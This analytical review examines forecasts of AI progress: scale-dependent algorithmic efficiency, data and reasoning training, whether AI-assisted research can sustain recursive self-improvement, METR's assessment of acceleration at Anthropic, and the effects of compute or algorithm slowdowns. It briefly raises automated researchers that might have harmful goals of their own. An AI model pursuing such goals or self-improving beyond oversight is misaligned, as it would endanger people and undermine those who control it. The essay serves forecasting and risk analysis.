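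Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares progress at the frontier with progress at a fixed amount of compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' original figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that growth would still have come from the one-time switch to Transformers.

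The difference may be larger than that. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, doubles efficiency at any scale. Forethought cites two later papers, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both papers found that the gain grows with compute.

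Forethought sees moderate evidence that governments could not hold back algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow. It infers that good scale-dependent methods become easier to notice with more compute. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so somebody would probably find it soon. Forethought also infers that delay could make a discovery more disruptive, because a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 today might cut it by a factor of 100 when developers have more compute.

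It finds weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. If each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, the next set might bring much larger or much smaller gains than the last, and nobody can tell which from the history of smaller models.

Forethought thinks scale dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either more or less likely. Progress at fixed compute seems to have been slower than people believed, which makes an explosion less likely. But many algorithms that today's researchers have had no reason to try might become useful in a future data centre, and automated researchers could find them quickly. Nobody can yet check this second possibility, whereas there is some data on past progress at fixed compute. Ho, who also allows for a higher overall rate of efficiency growth, now thinks an explosion is less likely than he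 did before, though still possible.

### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better training data accounts for most of the measured gains in efficiency. Developers once trained models on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter their data heavily, choose it to suit the tasks they care about, and generate much of it with other models. Ho finds this persuasive partly because companies spend so much on data. The data supplier Surge AI, for example, had over $1 billion in revenue.

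*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared the effects of newer data and newer training recipes. The researchers chose a publicly known recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data raised efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer recipes raised it by a factor of 3.7.

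Changing both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 44, so this experiment also shows that separate gains can't simply be multiplied.

The result supports Millidge for small models and public data, but may not hold at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the data carefully. A large model can learn from much more text, so strict filtering might leave it with too little. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Data filtering would then be the opposite of the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text experts wrote for training, which may be among the most valuable data companies now have.

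Distillation also raises an accounting problem. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the ability of the larger BERT with about 3 percent of the compute, a gain in efficiency of more than 30 times if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Researchers usually do leave it out, so they count the larger model's contribution as an improvement in algorithms.

### Reasoning training

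Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason before answering, usually by rewarding them for correct answers that a computer can check. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to these reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The shift falls outside the period they studied, and none of the yearly rates fully reflects it.

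Part of the gain comes from inference compute. If a developer gives a model 20 times as long to answer and its score rises, its training compute hasn't changed. A researcher whose equation includes only training compute and date would therefore attribute the whole rise to better methods. A fairer comparison would also count the compute used to run the model.

Developers also do not say how much training compute they use for reasoning training. If a company moves compute from pretraining to reasoning training, its total stays the same while capability rises, and researchers record an efficiency gain. But the company may be scaling up a method that had previously received very little compute. Such gains can come quickly while reasoning training is a small part of the compute budget, and they require much more compute once it is a large part.

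METR's 2026 update is consistent with a jump of this kind. It found that time horizons had doubled every three to four months since 2024, instead of every seven. Training compute did not speed up to match, so time horizon and compute no longer grew in the fixed proportion that Whitfill and colleagues had assumed. Better methods must have contributed more in those years, perhaps with some help from AI, but a single change could account for much of that increase. For example, if efficiency normally triples each year and one extra tenfold gain arrives within three years, the average gain over those years is 6.5 times a year. A forecaster who extends that average assumes that a discovery as large as reasoning training will arrive every three years.

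Reasoning training may work better on larger models. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes gets the right answer by itself, and Forethought cites several papers in which small models stopped improving much sooner than large ones. The method might have been nearly useless on a model the size of GPT-2, however well researchers understood it. If so, some of the progress in reasoning came from the compute that made the underlying models capable enough to benefit, but no published experiment shows how much.

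## Whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself

Forecasters also use estimates of past efficiency gains to judge how far AI could speed up its own development. In September and October 2026, researchers published two calculations of whether AI can help enough for progress to keep accelerating with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff. One puts AI's contribution below the required level, and the other puts it almost exactly at that level. In November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. All three results can be right, because progress can speed up a good deal without the acceleration sustaining itself.

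### Three factors that multiply

Cunningham and colleagues follow the feedback loop through one full round. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strength of the three links gives their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

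The return to research is r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody adds chips or staff. If it is below 1, progress is still faster than it would be without AI, but it slows unless people keep adding chips or staff.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They base the assumption about inputs on the staff of frontier companies, which has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

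They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 in the formula's units. They assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount.

Nobody has measured the remaining factor, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

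To estimate the real figure roughly, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, so the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. To average 15 percent a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

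Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research depends on compute as well as people, so making staff more productive raises research output less than proportionally. Correcting for either would push the product further below 1.

However, 9 percent is an average, and recent points have probably each raised productivity more than earlier ones did. Suppose productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first 10 points, then reached fourfold over the last 6. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last 6 points would have added about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

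The return to research is also largely a guess, because companies do not publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is below 1. On the other hand, estimates of efficiency growth range widely, and a higher one would raise the return:

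| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Product if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | about 42% | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | about 7% | 1.2 |

The first and last rows use estimates that Cunningham and colleagues themselves list, and the last row reverses their answer. Their result therefore suggests that the loop is near the threshold rather than safely below it.

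The figure of 6.5 depends on the assumption that an efficiency gain is worth as much as an equal increase in compute. If algorithms are scale-dependent, an efficiency gain may be worth less when compute isn't growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers who have enough compute to use it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop rising, however many new algorithms AI found.

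AI may also speed up only some of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would then need 50.5 percent as much compute as before, so overall efficiency would not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall once the remaining work limited it.

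### How much AI helps researchers

Better evidence on productivity would improve the calculation most directly, but the available figures vary greatly and measure different things. METR researchers found in a randomised trial that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes later data in which AI speeds developers up, but by then selection effects had made the trial unreliable. For example, if developers withhold from a trial the tasks they least want to do without AI, it will miss some of the largest gains.

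Surveys give higher figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

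A twelvefold gain is more than the ninefold gain that would have met Cunningham and colleagues' condition over 16 points. But the newer internal models also score higher, so the gain is spread over more points. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering them and one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

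Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, in a standard economic model where coding and all other research work matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

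The assumption about the value of the code is doubtful. A reader of Kwa's note objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Other METR researchers also disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Kwa's argument makes it hard to believe that AI has had almost no effect on research at Anthropic, but it does not show how much each new model adds, which the condition requires.

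### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

In many models of the feedback loop, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

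Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, distinguishes progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency here means how much of that work AI gets done with a given amount of inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model rather than train it.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can replace another, a company whose AI can do half the tasks could produce at most about 6 times as much research as its human staff would alone, even with unlimited computing power. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

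If only AI's capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. If its chips can do the work of nine researchers for every human employee, its research output can never exceed ten times what the humans would produce alone, however many tasks AI learns to do. For a software explosion, AI has to take over more of the work and the supply of AI labour has to grow.

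Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress by comparing it with the growth in research staff, and both returns must be above 1. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From these figures, he calculates a return of 3.45.

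Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values and found 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, so a software explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only capability is too slow | 7% |
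| Both are too slow | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, which he meant to cover the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

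His central rate combines four estimates, and each would give a different answer on its own:

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency return it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute needed for a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Pretraining compute needed for a language model of fixed ability | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Training compute needed to recognise images equally well | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
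| The part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

The first is closest to what Tadepalli wants to measure, but researchers inferred it from the prices of a few open models over a short period. The last may be the most relevant to a world where training runs cannot grow, and it would make an explosion impossible in his model. However, it concerns the cost of training, and developers might still make finished models cheaper to run.

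Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for training and experiments. Even if both returns were above 1, the loop could still fail if automated researchers had to wait for experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's less favourable estimate suggests. His estimates of the returns may also be too high for a scenario with fixed hardware, because compute was growing during the years he studied and he counts only staff as research input.

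Another factor the model omits could make an explosion more likely. If AI became better than any human at choosing what to research, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on a task AI could already do. The model also assumes that AI never automates all research, so it cannot show what would happen after full automation.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The two calculations depend mainly on public data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own records. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The blogger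 thezvi quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

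METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Most of AI's contribution comes from assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. If it had grown fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed to progress in both periods without explaining why the second was faster. METR's finding is good evidence that something other than faster compute growth raised the pace, but it does not show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Anthropic may also have got more help from AI partly by using more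 inference compute.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders are left having to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80 percent figure.

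METR also acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no significant shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

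The acceleration was larger than some close observers expected. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That is compatible with METR's result, since 80 percent of a doubling would be a speedup of about 1.8 times.

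### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic's acceleration may have come largely from reasoning training. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

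This is a serious alternative, and METR accepts that causes other than AI's help probably played a large role in late 2025. A one-time change in training would produce a steeper line that then stays straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI's help were the main cause and kept growing. About a year of scores is too little to tell these apart reliably. METR saw internal data that might settle the question, but Anthropic redacted it, so no one else can use it.

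*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another critique, replots METR's chart in several ways. The points also fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone would not explain the data. On this reading, the larger models caused part of the apparent acceleration and AI's help contributed less than METR believes, though 1.63 is still within METR's range.

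OpenAI also shows signs of acceleration. The company published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measures the error after pretraining, so later reasoning training cannot directly explain the change. But larger pretraining runs or training data that better matched the company's code could explain it, so the change is not clear evidence that AI's help caused the acceleration.

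### How progress can double while the loop is too weak

Suppose growth in chips and staff would by itself produce one unit of progress a year, and the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is 0.6. AI's help then adds 0.6 units. That improvement makes AI more helpful, which adds another 0.36, then 0.22, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 units. In general, when the return to research is 1 and outside inputs grow steadily, the full effect is:

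speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

| Speedup | Strength of the loop that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 0.23 |
| 1.6 times (dprkay's alternative) | 0.39 |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 0.50 |
| 2.5 times | 0.60 (Cunningham and colleagues' estimate) |
| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 0.67 |

Every value is below 1, so even a threefold speedup could come from a feedback loop that would weaken if the number of chips and staff stopped growing. METR's result therefore fits well with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6.

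A doubling could also fit with a stronger loop, because these figures assume that AI's help caused the whole speedup and has already had its full effect. AI has contributed heavily to research for only a short time, and each round of the loop takes months. If only the first round had taken effect so far, a doubling would imply a loop strength of 1. Even progress that was about to accelerate without limit would first have to double in speed.

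Tadepalli's result is compatible with both because it concerns the long run. His returns describe what happens as AI takes over nearly all research tasks, not when that will happen. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but strong enough later, once AI can do most of the work and runs cheaply enough to do a lot of it.

### Measuring the loop directly

In the most useful experiment, a company would give similar research teams the same staff and compute but models of different ability, and measure how much each team improved algorithmic efficiency. To meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a team whose model scored five ECI points higher would need to get about twice as much research done. If it got only 1.5 times as much done, the gain would be about 8 percent per ECI point, close to the present estimate.

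Such experiments are expensive, and the teams would need enough time for real advances to show. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. This is much cheaper but relies on the managers' opinions. Benchmarks are a poor substitute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that, even for public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

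Companies could also publish how much compute their current methods need to reach a fixed level of ability, both in training runs of several sizes and when running the finished model. If efficiency grew fast even in small runs of constant size, AI progress would depend less on growing compute, and the loop would be more likely to sustain itself on existing chips. The same figures would narrow estimates of the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition and of the efficiency rate that matters most in Tadepalli's. METR had access to Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic and inference efficiency, so at least one company already collects much of what outsiders would need. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", but did not say whether it would include these figures.

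## What happens to the argument when either factor slows, stops or speeds up

Without such figures, nobody can say exactly what would happen if growth in compute or algorithmic efficiency slowed, because each affects the other. The simplest calculation ignores that connection. Suppose again that a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, that compute grows fourfold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. If either factor slows to half its rate, it takes two years to grow as much as it used to in one.

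| What slows to half its rate | Growth in effective compute per year | Years until the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 times | 2.8 |
| Algorithms only | 6.9 times | 3.6 |
| Compute only | 6 times | 3.9 |
| Both | 3.5 times | 5.6 |

Slowing either factor alone delays the capability by about a year, and slowing both delays it by almost three. But the estimate for compute assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate with less compute to test them. If they can't, slowing compute also slows algorithmic progress, and the delay is longer.

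### Slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues describe this connection with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, E is experimental compute, and F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is the economists' formula for innovation, with experimental compute as the only research input. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute also grow in proportion to each other, the equations combine into one:

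growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when a developer uses 1 percent more training compute with the same methods, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 0.45. In the brackets, the 1 is the contribution of larger training runs, and λ/β is the contribution of the better methods that researchers find with larger experiments. Since s and λ/β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If λ/β is 1, half of that loss comes from slower algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who looked only at training runs would miss that half.

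They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. For week-long tasks at 50 percent, the delay is only about two years.

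A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress towards distant milestones has to happen after the slowdown starts. Suppose time horizons double every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away in 2028 arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. Delays would also be longer if extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales, and the two model families in the study show weak signs of this. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

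These results depend heavily on leaving research labour out of the second equation, which rules out a software explosion. Whitfill and colleagues therefore say their forecast applies only if compute is the main bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

In an appendix that adds human researchers to the calculation, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. This assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If AI increased the supply of research labour tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula would give a reduction of only about 28 percent. However, automated researchers also run on compute, so a shortage of chips would limit how many a company could use.

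The forecast dates of 2029 and 2033 for these milestones are already doubtful, because they extrapolate a seven-month doubling time and time horizons have since grown much faster. The reason for expecting a delay could still be right.

### Compute that stops growing

If compute stopped growing, progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model would gradually fade, because researchers could still run as many experiments as before but would learn less from each one. If β is 1 and efficiency had been tripling every year, it would rise 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of the 243-fold rise on the old trend.

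Automated researchers might do much better, but nobody knows how talent and compute combine when there is far more talent than compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model of the future. He writes that progress could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or "go vertical".

Both outcomes are possible with values of r and σ that researchers take seriously. The table below shows how much software efficiency would rise in the three years after a freeze, compared with a 27-fold rise if it kept tripling every year. In these calculations, AI does all the research from the first day, and research labour grows in proportion to efficiency. For simplicity, automated researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), there is no sudden jump in labour at the start, and software efficiency has no ceiling.

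| Returns to research (r) | Experiments limit all progress (σ = 0) | Labour and compute matter equally (σ = 1) | Only labour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4 times | 4.5 times | 7.8 times |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 14 times | Grows without limit within 2.7 years |
| 3 | 9.2 times | 119 times | Grows without limit within 1.4 years |

In the top left cell, efficiency growth has slowed to about 21 percent a year after three years. In the middle column, efficiency would keep tripling every year if r were exactly 2. At an r of 1.5, the outcome could be a strong slowdown or an explosion, depending on how well labour can replace experiments. We can't tell which to expect from Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, because one is near zero and the other is 2.58.

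The freeze also stops training compute from growing, an effect the table leaves out. On the old trend, effective compute would have grown 1,728-fold in three years, far more than even the 119-fold gain. With those values of r and σ, software would take about 4.7 years to make up for the lost compute, and would then move ahead of the old trend. A freeze can therefore delay dangerous capabilities and still end in an explosion.

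Duplicated work would slow this down. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.5, growth in the right-hand column becomes unlimited after 5.5 years instead of 2.7. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* similarly finds that limits on running research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated it.

All of this assumes that AI can already do all AI research. If compute stopped growing earlier, people would still have to do part of the work, and AI might never improve enough to take it over. An early freeze could therefore prevent an explosion that a later one might not. Tadepalli's simulations were most sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress, so better data on past efficiency gains would help forecasters judge the effect of a freeze.

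### Slower algorithms

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a striking claim about slower progress. Even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, they argue, the combined research effort of people and AI would still grow far more rapidly than it has before. The calculation behind this has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.
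2. The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.
3. The compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.
4. The number of automated researchers that companies could run therefore grows 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

Growing 25-fold in a year is an increase of 2,400 percent, 600 times the human growth rate of 4 percent. Dividing that increase by 100 gives 24 percent a year, still six times the human rate.

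The claim is true only if "100 times slower" means dividing the yearly percentage by 100, which is an odd way to slow exponential growth. If AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, AI research effort would take 100 years to grow 25-fold. That is about 3.3 percent a year, less than the human rate.

Slower growth would also postpone the time when AI's research effort matches humanity's. Suppose, for illustration, that AI now contributes a thousandth as much as people do. It would catch up in about 2.2 years if it grew 25-fold a year, in about 39 years if it grew 24 percent a year, and never if it grew 3.3 percent a year.

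But a hundredfold slowdown is an extreme test. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures also show what would happen if only algorithms stopped improving. They estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and they assume that inference gets cheaper as fast as effective training compute grows. One of their footnotes gives a less favourable rule, in which halving the cost of inference takes four times as much effective training compute.

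| What happens | Growth in AI research effort per year, main assumption | With the less favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing | 34 times | 9 times |
| Algorithms stop improving | 11 times | 5 times |
| Compute stops growing | 3 times | 1.7 times |

The first figure is higher than 25 because MacAskill and Moorhouse round 4.5 × 3 down to 10. In every case, AI's research effort grows much faster than humanity's. Growth probably can't continue at the rates given for stalled algorithms, because there is a limit to how far longer training can make a small model match a large one. But the claim that AI effort would outgrow human effort would hold for at least a while even if either factor stopped growing completely.

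MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or roughly one doubling a year, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. At 24 percent a year, effort would grow less than ninefold over the decade. The present rate of 25-fold a year is about 4.6 doublings, so their argument could survive growth slowing by a factor of about 4.6, but not by a factor of 100.

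Their conservative scenario roughly halves the growth rate of AI research effort, to about 2.3 doublings a year. In it, training compute stops growing once AI research effort matches humanity's, while each year inference compute doubles and efficiency rises 2.5-fold. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which by their formula would produce more than 300 years of technological progress at the current pace.

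That formula counts only thinking, but researchers in many fields also need laboratories and have to wait for experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test another formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers become much less useful once they have done the work that can happen in parallel. Under this formula, ten million times as many researchers would advance technology only about 13 times as fast. The formula also ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear when this is included. They reply that AI could design far better experiments, and that enough progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine hardly changed.

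A century of progress in mathematics would probably be much less dangerous than a century of progress in weapons. Research effort increases the danger if it produces harmful technology faster than people can build defences, or if the automated researchers have harmful goals themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that faster progress is worse overall, but they compare the strain on human decisions to a world where technology changed at its usual pace and everyone was awake for only 100 minutes a day. As an example, they note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A slowdown would ease this problem even if AI's research effort still grew far faster than humanity's, because people's ability to respond depends on how fast the technology arrives.

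### Both factors in one model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which updates the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, models both factors and AI's effect on them. It divides progress into three stages. First, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. Next, it matches the best human researcher at "research taste", the ability to choose a research direction, select good experiments and learn from the results. Finally, it improves itself towards superintelligence.

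In the model, larger training runs make AI more capable, and the company also needs compute to run the AI and to carry out experiments. Better coding speeds up the experiments, but this helps less as compute for them runs short. Better research taste gets more progress out of each experiment, so in this model it is the main way AI progress can keep accelerating when compute is scarce.

The project's researchers tested whether better taste would be enough once AI had automated all the research, with no additional compute and no further improvement in coding. In 38 percent of their simulations, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the formula from their earlier model. By this estimate, a freeze on compute would more likely than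 not prevent an explosion driven by taste alone. In some simulations, progress slows and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more compute.

The forecast dates are sensitive to compute, but other assumptions matter at least as much. With its central settings, the earlier model predicted superhuman coding in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. The project attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

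| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in compute and human staff | about 1 year later |
| Experimental compute as an input to research | about 1 year later |
| Diminishing returns to research, and less help from AI before it reaches superhuman coding | about 2 years later |
| Other settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year later |

This table compares two versions of a model, so it doesn't show what a slowdown of a particular size would do. The first change also combines compute with staff. But the table suggests that expectations about algorithms and automation have affected the forecast roughly as much as expectations about compute have.

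The project's assumption that each doubling of the time horizon will take less effective compute than the last matters even more, though it has little to do with either factor. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, dropping this assumption delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If time horizons also double every four months, as they have recently, the date becomes 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this assumption alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

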